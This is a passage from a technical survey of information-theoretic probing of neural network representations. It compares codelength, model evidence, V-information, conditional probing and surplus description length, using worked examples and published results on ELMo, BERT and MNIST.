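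Pruned probe sizes are a poor way to compare representations, though. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. On layer 1, the pruned part-of-speech probe was 878-42-172 for the trained model and 876-50-228 for the random one, and the named-entity probe was 509-16-35 and 551-18-36. The codelengths differed much more clearly, at 209 against 273 kilobits for part of speech and 27 against 34 for named entities. Unit counts leave out how precisely each surviving weight must be sent and how well the probe predicts.

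### Why the two codes agree on language and not on images

On MNIST, Blier and Ollivier's best variational codelength was 22.2 kilobits in their results table and 24.1 in their text. Their prequential codelength was 4.10 kilobits, about a sixth as long. On CIFAR-10, the variational codelength was 89.0 kilobits and the prequential codelength was 45.3. This surprised them, because variational training minimises the variational codelength directly, while the prequential code uses ordinary training. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and predicted poorly, with under 67% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 93.3% for the best prequential network. Bornschein and colleagues have since widened the gap on MNIST by using better training methods to shorten the prequential code to about 3.0 kilobits.

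Voita and Titov did not find this pattern on language. For part of speech on ELMo's first layer, the variational code took 85 kilobits and the prequential code 96. Where the gaps were larger, the prequential code was usually the longer one, the reverse of the results on images. For classifying relations between words from layer 0, the task with the fewest training labels, the prequential code took 15.9 kilobits and the variational code 11.5, probably because the early blocks make up a large share of the prequential code when the dataset is small. The two codes occasionally led to different conclusions. On a coreference task (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code on layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random model than for the trained one, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8. The prequential code was shorter for the trained model, at 55 kilobits against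 65.

Theory gives some reason to expect agreement. For simple models that meet strong conditions, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all need about ½ log2 n bits per weight on top of the unavoidable uncertainty in n labels. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually meet none of these conditions.

The *posterior* is the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the labels by Bayes' rule. The variational codelength is shortest when β equals the posterior, and it then equals the *Bayesian codelength*. For any other β, it is longer by the divergence between β and the posterior. Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible sources for the gap they found. Training may not have found the best β. They also allowed only distributions that treat the weights as independent of one another, and perhaps none of these comes close to the posterior. Finally, the Bayesian codelength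 may be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior caused the gap, because they tried several.

Voita and Titov guess that the particular variational method was at fault, and Bornschein and colleagues also note that the posterior of a modern network is difficult to approximate. But a more flexible β does not reliably solve the problem. *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) reports that more expressive approximations can predict significantly worse than simpler ones, and attributes this to training that switches off too many hidden units.

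The two sets of experiments differ in both the variational method and the problem, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The problem seems at least as likely an explanation as the method. An image network has to learn everything from pixels, whereas a probe on ELMo starts from vectors that already encode most of what it needs, and a few dozen hidden units are enough. For small probes on frozen representations, Voita and Titov's results are more relevant. A researcher with a large probe should compute both codes.

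In practice the prequential code is easier to run, since it needs only an ordinary probe trained several times, while the variational code needs a different kind of probe and a different loss. But the variational code gives separate codelengths for the weights and the labels, and it doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) chose it for these reasons in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, where they tell cause from effect by checking in which direction a pair of variables compresses better.

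### Scoring a representation by model evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that probing should measure the *inductive bias* a representation provides for a task, meaning how far it tilts a learner towards the right solution before the learner has seen any labels. Their score is the *model evidence*, or marginal likelihood, of the labels:

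p(y | x) = ∫ pθ(y | x) α(θ) dθ.

A probe's model evidence is the probability it gives to the whole set of labels before training, averaged over all possible draws of its weights from the prior. A representation's score is the highest evidence that any probe in a chosen class, such as linear probes, achieves on it.

The Bayesian codelength is log2(1/evidence), in bits. For a given probe and prior, the variational codelength is never shorter than this. The evidence can also be computed prequentially, by predicting the labels one at a time and updating the prior after each. Suppose a probe has one parameter θ, the probability of "yes", with a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and three labels arrive, all "yes". The average of θ³ over the prior is 1/4, so the labels take 2 bits. Predicting them one at a time gives probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and their product is also 1/4. The prequential code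 used for probing instead predicts with a single trained probe and updates it only between blocks.

Immer and colleagues want to remove some odd results of treating probing as a measure of information. No layer can contain more information about the labels than the text it is computed from, so such a measure can never favour BERT over raw words, whereas model evidence can. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. A very flexible probe on raw text could produce almost any labelling, so its prior is spread thinly over a vast number of them, and encoding the right one may take nearly 1,000 bits. If one in a million random linear probes on BERT gets the labels right, encoding them takes at most about 20 bits plus the log loss of those probes.

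The same reasoning applies to random encoders, on which a probe may reach high accuracy, but only by moving its weights further from their prior. It also gives a rule for choosing the probe's size. A bigger probe usually fits its training labels better, but its evidence rises only if the better fit outweighs the penalty for spreading its prior more widely.

Immer and colleagues tested the measure on tasks about single words, links between words and whole sentences. On some of these tasks, fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, had a better inductive bias than BERT.

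Evidence depends heavily on the prior. Making the prior ten times wider can lengthen the code by as much as 3.3 bits for every weight that the labels determine precisely, even if the trained probe's predictions stay the same. For 100 such weights, the increase can reach 330 bits, more than the whole codelength of representation A in the earlier example. Researchers therefore tune the prior. Blier and Ollivier, for example, chose a standard deviation of 0.05 because it gave the shortest codes. However, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) warns that maximising the evidence, or the variational bound on it, can overfit. The risk is probably small when a researcher tunes one or two numbers, which Alice could send in a few dozen bits, and much larger when the tuned quantities number in the millions.

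*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises a different objection, that model evidence is a single number and can't be used to test competing explanations of how the bias arises. If fastText scores higher than BERT on a task, we can't tell from the score alone whether that is because fastText's vectors are shorter, because they ignore context, or for some other reason.

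## V-information: what a limited predictor can use

Immer and colleagues turned to model evidence partly because, by the standard measure, no layer of a network can contain more information about a concept than the raw text. V-information also avoids this problem, by measuring how many bits a representation saves in predicting the concept when the predictor must come from a chosen set, such as all linear probes. A layer can be much more useful than the text to a predictor limited in this way.

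### Why no layer beats the raw text

Imagine an observer who knows the true probability of every label given every representation. Nobody can predict the labels with a lower average log loss than this ideal observer, whose loss per label is the *conditional entropy* H(Y | R). Here Y is the label and R the representation. Without the representation, the ideal observer's loss is the *entropy* H(Y), which is 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label. The mutual information is the difference:

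I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

Applying a function to data cannot increase the data's mutual information with anything else, a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. A layer's representation is a function of the text, so it can at best preserve the text's information about a label.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should estimate mutual information. On average, a probe's loss on new examples exceeds H(Y | R) by the divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. H(Y) minus that loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is. Under their definition, it is not a fault if a large probe learns the task by itself, as Hewitt and Liang worried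 it might, because the ideal observer has also learned the task.

The other consequence is a proof that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. The proof assumes that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, so the sentence can be recovered from its vectors. Since each can be computed from the other, neither can contain more information about the label. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about language, such as how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, and would give the same result for any encoder that gives different sentences different vectors.

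Pimentel and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models, in which a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. They show that two prompts can share a last-token vector only if the model's weights fall in a set with zero volume. Random initialisation avoids this set with probability 1, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, and deliberately rounding the weights can give two prompts the same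 vector. Still, the assumption looks safe for the models that researchers now probe most.

The experiments in the same 2020 paper fit the theory less well. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes for part of speech in eleven languages on multilingual BERT and on fastText, keeping the best of 50 probes for each estimate. In English, the loss was 0.23 bits per word on BERT and 0.39 on fastText, but in Turkish it was 0.36 on BERT and 0.23 on fastText. BERT had the lower loss in only five languages. An ideal observer could never do worse with BERT, because it could identify the word from BERT's vector and look up the fastText vector. Real probes sometimes did worse because they had too little data to learn this function. The estimates therefore reflected how hard the information was to extract as well as how much there was. Pimentel and colleagues end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction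 rigorously, which they do not attempt themselves.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) adopts the same formulation but notes that nobody can compute the mutual information exactly. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reject the formulation. Their counterexample is a function that gives every distinct sentence its own integer. The integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, yet nobody would call the integer and the representation equally useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

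The argument applies beyond linguistics. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a mathematical question with a unique answer already determines that answer, so training a model cannot add Shannon information about the answer. Training can only make the information easier to use.

### Limiting the observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with a limited one. A *predictive family*, written V, is the set of predictors the observer may use, for example all linear probes or all networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. Each predictor f takes a representation r and returns a probability for every label, written f[r]. It must also return probabilities when given no representation, which is written ∅.

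The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach with the representation:

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[log2(1 / f[R](Y))].

The *V-entropy* H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the predictor receives only ∅. (Strictly, both are infimums, since a family may approach its lowest loss without reaching it.) V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

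A set of predictors V counts as a predictive family only if it satisfies *optional ignorance*, which means the observer can always ignore the representation. Formally, if some predictor in V can output a certain set of label probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those probabilities for every input, including ∅. A linear probe with zero weights ignores the representation because its output depends only on its bias, the constant added to the weighted sum.

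A linear probe without a bias shows why the condition matters. Suppose 95% of labels are "yes" and the representation is a single number, equally likely to be 1 or −1 and unrelated to the label. Without the representation, an observer who knows the label frequencies has a loss of 0.29 bits per label. The probe's best option is to give both labels even odds, for a loss of 1 bit, because any nonzero weight would favour "yes" for one input and "no" for the other. An irrelevant number would then appear to destroy 0.71 bits of information. With a bias, the probe can set the weight to zero and always give "yes" a probability of 0.95, so the V-information is zero, as it should be.

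### Properties, and how computation creates information

V-information is never negative because of optional ignorance. V contains a predictor that sees the representation but gives the same output as the best predictor without it, so seeing the representation cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. If the representation is independent of the label, the V-information is zero.

When V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, because the best predictor then outputs the true probability of each label given each representation. If V instead contains linear functions that predict the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, V-information equals R² (the share of variance that a linear regression explains) multiplied by the variance of the target. The R² of a linear probe on a numerical quantity is therefore a rescaled V-information.

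V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. Modern cryptography assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are quick to compute but not to reverse. If V contains all fast programs and h is such a function, an observer can predict h(X) perfectly from X but can learn little about X from h(X). Xu and colleagues used videos of handwritten digits moving in a fully predictable way to test whether this sensitivity to difficulty is useful. Every pair of frames from a video has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot reveal their order. With an image-generating network as the predictive family, V-information did reveal the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart.

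For probing, the most important property of V-information is that computation can increase it. Suppose a family of ordinary text classifiers must predict the topics of encrypted messages. An observer with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain text have the same mutual information with the topic. But the classifiers can extract almost no information about the topic from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text, so decryption raises V-information from near zero. A trained network can similarly turn raw text into vectors from which a linear classifier can predict parts of speech.

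*Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses this property to study speech models, measuring how much information about prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech, linear classifiers can extract from a model's internal states. The classifiers are linear because the model's last step, which turns its final state into a prediction, is also linear. Scrambling the states with a reversible function would preserve all their mutual information with the prosody labels but destroy the V-information. A low score therefore does not show that a model lacks the information, since it could be present in a nonlinear form.

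The choice of predictor family can also change the results. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property and do not single out one as correct.

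### The exclusive-or of two bits

Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Together the bits determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A linear probe given the two bits computes a score w1 × a + w2 × b + c and converts it to a probability that the label is 1.

| a | b | Label | Score |
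|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 + c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 + c |

The probe needs high scores in the middle two rows and low scores in the outer two. But the middle scores add up to w1 + w2 + 2c, and so do the outer ones, so raising the middle total raises the outer total equally. Log loss is a convex function of the score, meaning that moving a score in the right direction from zero lowers the loss by less than moving it equally far in the wrong direction raises it. The best choice is therefore a score of zero in every row. The probe then always predicts even odds, and its loss is 1 bit per label, the same as without seeing a and b, so its V-information is 0 bits.

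A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on this representation even though the representation has no V-information for linear probes. The score a + b − ½ is positive in the last three rows and negative in the first, so a probe that uses it gets three of the four cases right. The probe's gains on the three correct answers can never outweigh its loss on the wrong one.

Now add the product a × b as a third feature. The exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab, so the probe can use the score

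k × (a + b − 2ab − ½),

which is k/2 when the label is 1 and −k/2 when it is 0. With k = 10, the loss is about 0.01 bits per label, and it falls towards zero as k grows. The V-information is 1 bit. The product contains no information that was not already in a and b, and anyone could have computed it from them. But the linear probe could not. A probe with a small hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or itself, so for that family the V-information is 1 bit with or without the third feature.

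The value of 1 bit requires weights of unlimited size. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network in which a linear probe can read off both an input feature and the exclusive-or of two input features. The largest weight in the probe is 13.3 for the exclusive-or and 4 for the single feature. Both concepts are fully usable if V allows any linear probe, but the single feature becomes easier to use if V limits the size of the weights, as common training methods do in effect. Researchers who compare V-information between concepts should therefore state any limit on the weights as part of the definition of V.

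### Estimating it from data

The definitions involve the true distribution of representations and labels, and a researcher has only a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Suppose the log-probability that any predictor in V gives any label lies between −B and B. Let the estimate be the difference between the lowest losses that V can reach on N independent examples, with and without the representation. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

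4 × C_N + 2B × √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

C_N is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family's log-probabilities, a measure of how well they can fit random noise on N examples. It is larger for richer families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Estimators of mutual information have no comparable guarantee in high dimensions. For example, one popular estimator cannot return a value above the logarithm of the number of examples it processes together.

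The bound is weak in practice. If the probe must give every label a probability of at least 0.01, B is 6.6 bits. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.36 bits, over a third of the one bit that a yes-or-no label can provide at most. Reducing that term to 0.036 bits takes a million examples. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the bound is too loose to show that one layer beats another by a few hundredths of a bit.

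The limit on log-probabilities also excludes ordinary linear probes unless the researcher caps their weights or probabilities, because large weights can push a label's probability arbitrarily close to zero. The bound assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in V on the sample. This is realistic for linear probes, whose training loss has no local minimum worse than the best one, but not for large networks. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), who use a language model as the family in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, state that they can only assume training has reached the best predictor.

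Researchers usually estimate V-information from the loss on held-out examples instead. This is safer with a flexible family, which could memorise its training labels, but it makes the estimate sensitive to overfitting. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) fine-tuned four language models for ten epochs on SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth epoch, the estimated V-information was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had barely dropped. The models had begun to assign lower probability to the right answers before they started to give wrong ones.

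### What a layer adds to a baseline

Many studies compare a layer with a baseline, such as the fixed word vectors a model starts from, by training a probe on each and subtracting the scores. This can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose a label has four equally likely values, so identifying it takes 2 bits, and the baseline reveals one bit while the layer reveals the other. A probe on either alone extracts 1 bit, so the difference is zero. But a probe trained on both extracts 2 bits, so the layer adds 1 bit.

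Hewitt and colleagues measure this addition directly with *conditional V-information*:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R),

where B is the baseline. They train one probe on the baseline joined to the layer's vector, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract the losses. For the difference to be non-negative, V must allow a predictor to ignore any part of its input while using the rest.

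They applied the method to ELMo using linear probes, with the model's fixed word vectors (layer 0) as the baseline. The table shows how many bits each of ELMo's two contextual layers adds to this baseline, measured both by subtracting the results of separate probes and by conditional probing.

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
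|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditional probing removes most of the clear advantage that layer 1 has over layer 2 for part of speech under subtraction. Layer 2 had lost some information about the identity of the words, but a probe that receives the word vectors separately does not need that information from the layer. Hewitt and Liang had suspected a similar reason for their probes' higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer.

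The difference is larger in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers. Measured by subtraction, information about part of speech declines in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available from the word vectors declines, and that the rest remains usable much deeper in the network. Conditioning also reduces the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it does not change the overall pattern for named entities and sentiment. So the method corrects a mistaken conclusion about properties that a word's identity mostly determines.

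In theory, the conditional value is always at least as large as the subtracted one, because a probe can ignore the baseline. Yet for sentiment on layer 1, the conditional value is 0.17 bits and the subtracted value is 0.18. The measurements are evidently uncertain by at least about 0.01 bits, which is the whole gap between ELMo's layers on named entities.

A conditional score can also mislead when the data change. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. The studies differed in their reported sampling error and in their true effects, and the network had to use the scatter of the results to infer how much the true effects varied. Garg then used linear probes to predict the total weight that an ideal statistician would give to the studies, with the reported sampling errors as the baseline. Adding the network's representation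 to the baseline raised R² by 0.58 on data like the training data, but by only 0.31 on data dominated by sampling error. The smaller gain makes the representation look worse on the second kind of data.

The new data, however, contained less information about the hidden variation. A linear predictor given features of the complete input could improve on the baseline by 0.62 on the original data and by 0.33 on the new data. The representation gave about 95% of this possible improvement on both datasets. Garg calls the possible improvement the *headroom*, the gap between a floor, which a simple baseline reaches, and a ceiling, which the full input allows. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can beat an ideal predictor on the full input, so that predictor's score is the right upper limit.

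Garg also computed floors for well-known findings about language models, using classifiers that saw only short sequences of letters or words in the input text. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat had reported accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. The text-only classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.98, so we can learn little about the model from the probes' scores. By contrast, a text-only classifier trained to judge statements comparing numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations (0.49), whereas probes on the model reached 0.97. Those probes must have used information that counts of letters and words do not supply.

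### Scoring single examples

V-information is an average over a distribution. Ethayarajh and colleagues break it down into a score for each example, the *pointwise V-information*:

PVI(x → y) = log2 g′[x](y) − log2 g[∅](y).

Here g′ is the best predictor in V that sees the input, and g is the best one that does not. Computing the score requires two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on inputs with their labels and the other on the same labels with empty inputs, which teaches it only the label frequencies. The score for a held-out example is the log-probability that the first copy gives the correct label minus the log-probability that the second copy gives it. The average over all held-out examples is the estimated V-information.

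The score for a single example can be negative even though the true average cannot. If 95% of labels are "yes", the copy without inputs gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. If the copy with inputs gives a "yes" example only 0.5, the score is −0.93 bits. Even at 0.9, which still counts as a correct prediction, the score is slightly negative. A negative score means that the copy without inputs gave the example's label a higher probability than the copy with inputs did.

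Strongly negative scores can expose errors in the data. With BERT as the family, some of the lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, were mislabeled. Across three datasets, examples that BERT got right scored on average 2.5 to 3 bits higher than those it got wrong, and its predictions started to fail at around 0.5 bits in each dataset, although the datasets had different sets of labels. Different models' scores had a correlation above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, so an example that is hard for one model may not be hard for another.

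Frey and Ethayarajh used pointwise scores in 2026 to study whether online sellers have adapted their product descriptions to AI shopping agents. They collected over six million Etsy listings and had GPT-5-mini, as a stand-in for ChatGPT, decide whether to select each product. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict this decision with and without the listing's text, separately for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release, and compared the scores of held-out listings. Listings from after the release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision, over 40% of the largest possible increase. The increase held across prompts and model families, and did not appear in a comparison text that regulations prescribe. In a test with people, the same listings had become little or no more informative.

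The measurement shows that the text now makes the agent's decision more predictable, which could mean clearer rejections as well as selections. The data are observational, and the study does not claim that sellers set out to influence machines. Some may have copied successful listings. The study shows an advantage of measuring information relative to a family of predictors, because the same text can gain usable information for a language model while gaining almost none for people.

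### Counting limited data

V-information assumes that the observer has already found the best predictor in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop this assumption. They wanted to repair the 2020 argument about probing, which held only for an observer with unlimited data. Their observer starts with a family of predictors and a prior over them, sees N labelled examples, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The *Bayesian mutual information* is the observer's expected log loss on a new label without the representation, minus its expected loss with it:

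I_θ(R → Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N),

where d_N stands for the N examples. Both losses are averages over the true distribution, not over what the observer believes, so a confident but mistaken observer gets no credit.

Bayesian mutual information can be negative, which is its most obvious difference from V-information. Suppose a representation and a label each take one of two values with equal probability and are unrelated, but the observer starts out believing that they match two times in three. Without the representation, the observer's log loss is 1 bit per label. With it, the observer gives the correct label a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so the average loss is 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits at first, and it rises toward zero as examples correct the belief.

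Under some technical conditions, the quantity approaches a limit as the amount of data grows. This limit is the mutual information if the true distribution is among the observer's possible beliefs, and the V-information of the family otherwise. The values between zero examples and the limit show how fast a representation becomes useful, and each corresponds to one point on the loss-data curve.

Pimentel and Cotterell measured these values for part of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with 50 training sets ranging from a single example to the whole corpus. Their probes had up to two hidden layers. They could not compute the full Bayesian update for such networks, so they used the single most probable setting of the weights. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, provided the most information. With few examples of grammatical relations, BERT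 and its relatives did worse than no representation at all, while fastText helped. The BERT-family vectors are long, and a probe with a weak prior easily overfits to a handful of examples. Random word vectors started far behind fastText on part of speech but slowly approached it as the data grew. Both give each word a fixed vector, so an ideal observer could extract the same information from either, and they differ only in how many examples a probe needs to extract it.

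The researchers argue that Bayesian mutual information is better for probing than codelength because it converges as the dataset grows, while total codelength grows without limit. This advantage is limited, since codelength per label and the compression ratio also converge, and a researcher comparing two representations on the same dataset can use the total codelengths directly. Bayesian mutual information does show at which dataset sizes a representation helps, which can't be seen from a total codelength.

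### Two representations that tie on V-information

V-information reflects the limits of the predictor family, but not how much data is needed to find the best predictor in it. Hewitt and colleagues state that they are not concerned with how many examples the probe needs, because the definition refers to the best predictor.

In the earlier example, the labels are balanced, so the V-entropy is 1 bit, and the probes on representations A and B both end with a loss of 0.2 bits per label. If no linear probe can do better, each representation has a V-information of 0.8 bits for linear probes. But their codelengths differ, at 310 bits for A and 430 for B, because the probe on B learned more slowly.

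The exclusive-or example shows how such gaps can arise. Suppose one representation consists of a, b and their product, and another adds 4,093 entries of random noise to these three. A linear probe can ignore the noise by giving it zero weight, so both representations have a V-information of exactly 1 bit. After 20 labels, there is about a 99% chance that a probe on the short representation has seen all four combinations of a and b, in which case it can predict every later label. A probe on the long representation has more weights than labels, so it can fit the same 20 labels using the noise alone. It needs many more labels to pick out the useful entries, so the long representation has a longer codelength.

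Hewitt and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary, and note that codelength also requires choosing a predictor family. The choice between the measures depends on how many labels a study's conclusions assume. V-information suits studies that ask whether a network represents a concept in a form linear probes can use at all. To compare how quickly a learner with a limited number of labels could pick up the concept, codelength is the better fit.

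## How the number of labelled examples changes the ranking

Codelength and probe accuracy are both measured at a particular number of labels. If two representations' loss-data curves cross, either measure can rank them one way on a small dataset and the other way on a large one. Whitney and colleagues show that such reversals happen on real tasks. They propose choosing a target loss and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it.

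### Slices and areas

Write L(n) for the height of the loss-data curve at n examples, averaged over different random samples of that size. Whitney and colleagues locate the existing measures on this curve:

- Held-out loss is the height of the curve at one value of n, which makes it a vertical slice.
- Mutual information comes from the height that the curve approaches as n grows without limit, if the probe is flexible enough to represent any function.
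- Codelength is the area under the curve from zero to n.

Of the three, only mutual information does not depend on n, and it ignores how many examples the probe needed.

### A noisy label against the raw bits

Whitney and colleagues construct a case in which the ranking must reverse. Each input is a string of d random bits. The label is the parity of a fixed, hidden subset of these bits (1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise). One representation is the label, randomly flipped with probability α. The other is the raw string.

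When d = 100 and α = 0.1, a probe that copies the noisy bit is right 90% of the time from the first example onwards, and more data does not improve it. On the raw string, each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2 with 100 unknowns, one for each position that might belong to the subset. Until the examples include 100 independent equations, which takes about 102 random examples on average, the learner can do little better than guess. After that, Gaussian elimination recovers the subset exactly, and every prediction is correct.

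The ranking by codelength reverses at a larger number of labels than the ranking by held-out loss. On the noisy bit, a probe given the error rate needs 0.47 bits per label. On the raw string, an ideal learner needs 1 bit for each independent equation and no more bits once it has 100 of them, so its total stops at 100 bits. The noisy bit therefore has the shorter codelength until 0.47 × n reaches 100, at about 213 labels. Between roughly 102 and 213 labels, held-out loss is lower for the raw string, but codelength is shorter for the noisy bit on the same dataset.

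This is the catch-up phenomenon again, and it can last much longer on real data. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, compared two simple models that predict each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one from the previous character and one from the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. The other model predicted better from then on, but its total codelength did not become shorter until about 310,000 characters.

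The parity example also depends on the learner. Gaussian elimination can find the hidden subset, but a linear probe cannot, for the same reason it cannot compute an exclusive-or. If the subset has two or more positions, a linear probe on the raw string needs 1 bit per label at every dataset size, so the noisy bit always ranks higher.

### Reversals on digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues then looked for reversals on two real tasks. The first was identifying handwritten digits from MNIST, using three representations: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the eight-number code from a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trained on MNIST itself. A VAE is a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. The second task was part-of-speech tagging from the layers of ELMo, with the same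 probe as Voita and Titov. The table gives losses and codelengths in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The small dataset has 60 examples for digits and 461 for parts of speech, and the large one has 31,936 and 474,838.

| Representation | Loss, small | Codelength, small | Loss, large | Codelength, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: CIFAR features | 0.88 | 122.75 | 0.05 | 2,165 |
| Digits: raw pixels | 1.54 | 147.34 | 0.10 | 5,002 |
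| Digits: VAE features | 0.70 | 93.8 | 0.13 | 4,898 |
| Part of speech: ELMo layer 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| Part of speech: ELMo layer 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 |
| Part of speech: ELMo layer 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

With 60 labelled digits, the VAE features rank first on both measures. With 31,936, the CIFAR features have less than half the codelength of the VAE features, and the VAE features have the highest loss of the three. The VAE features have eight dimensions, so a probe has little to learn, which probably explains why they do well with few labels, but eight numbers also leave out details that separate some digits. On parts of speech, layer 0 has the shortest codelength at 461 labels and by far the longest at 474,838. Layer 0 gives each word a fixed vector, so a probe can quickly learn the usual tag of a common word but can't use the rest of the sentence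 to improve on it.

The two measures also give different rankings at a single dataset size. On the large set of digits, the loss is lower on the pixels than on the VAE features, but the codelength is still slightly shorter on the VAE features because the loss on them is lower when there are few examples.

However, the small datasets are very small. With 60 images, there are about six examples of each digit, and the pixel codelength of 147 nats is longer than the 138 nats needed to send the labels without a probe. The large datasets are more than 500 times the size of the small ones. These results show that reversals occur, but a researcher with tens of thousands of labels is at much less risk than one with a few hundred. Whitney and colleagues object that accuracy and codelength produce a ranking in either situation, without showing whether any probe has learned the task.

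### Surplus description length

To get such a warning, the researcher has to say what counts as learning the task. Whitney and colleagues do this with a target loss, written ε. The *surplus description length* is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at the target:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε),

where the sum runs over every n, without an upper limit. In a first version of the definition, the line sits at the ideal observer's loss, so the surplus is the number of extra bits that the prequential code uses compared with the best possible code. Since nobody can compute the ideal observer's loss for real data, they replace it with a loss that the researcher chooses.

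For representations A and B from the earlier example, each label beyond the first 1,000 adds 0.2 bits to both codelengths but nothing to the surplus above 0.2 bits per label.

| Labels | Codelength, A | Codelength, B | Compression ratio, A | Compression ratio, B | Surplus above 0.2, A | Surplus above 0.2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 | 430 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 110 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 2,110 | 2,230 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 110 | 230 |

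At 10,000 labels, the compression ratios suggest that the concept is about equally easy to extract from A and B. The surplus still shows that a probe on B needs about twice as many bits to learn it. (The difference between the codelengths, 120 bits, does not change either, so a researcher who reports differences instead of ratios loses nothing here.)

The surpluses of 110 and 230 bits equal the learning costs found earlier because the target happens to be each probe's final loss. The two measures differ for a representation with no trace of the concept. Its learning cost is zero, but with a target of 0.2 its surplus grows by 0.8 bits with every label, without limit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* returns to subtracting the final model's own loss, arguing that surplus description length requires effectively unlimited data and a best possible loss that may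 be unknown.

### Epsilon sample complexity

The second measure that Whitney and colleagues propose is simpler. The *epsilon sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples at which the loss reaches the target:

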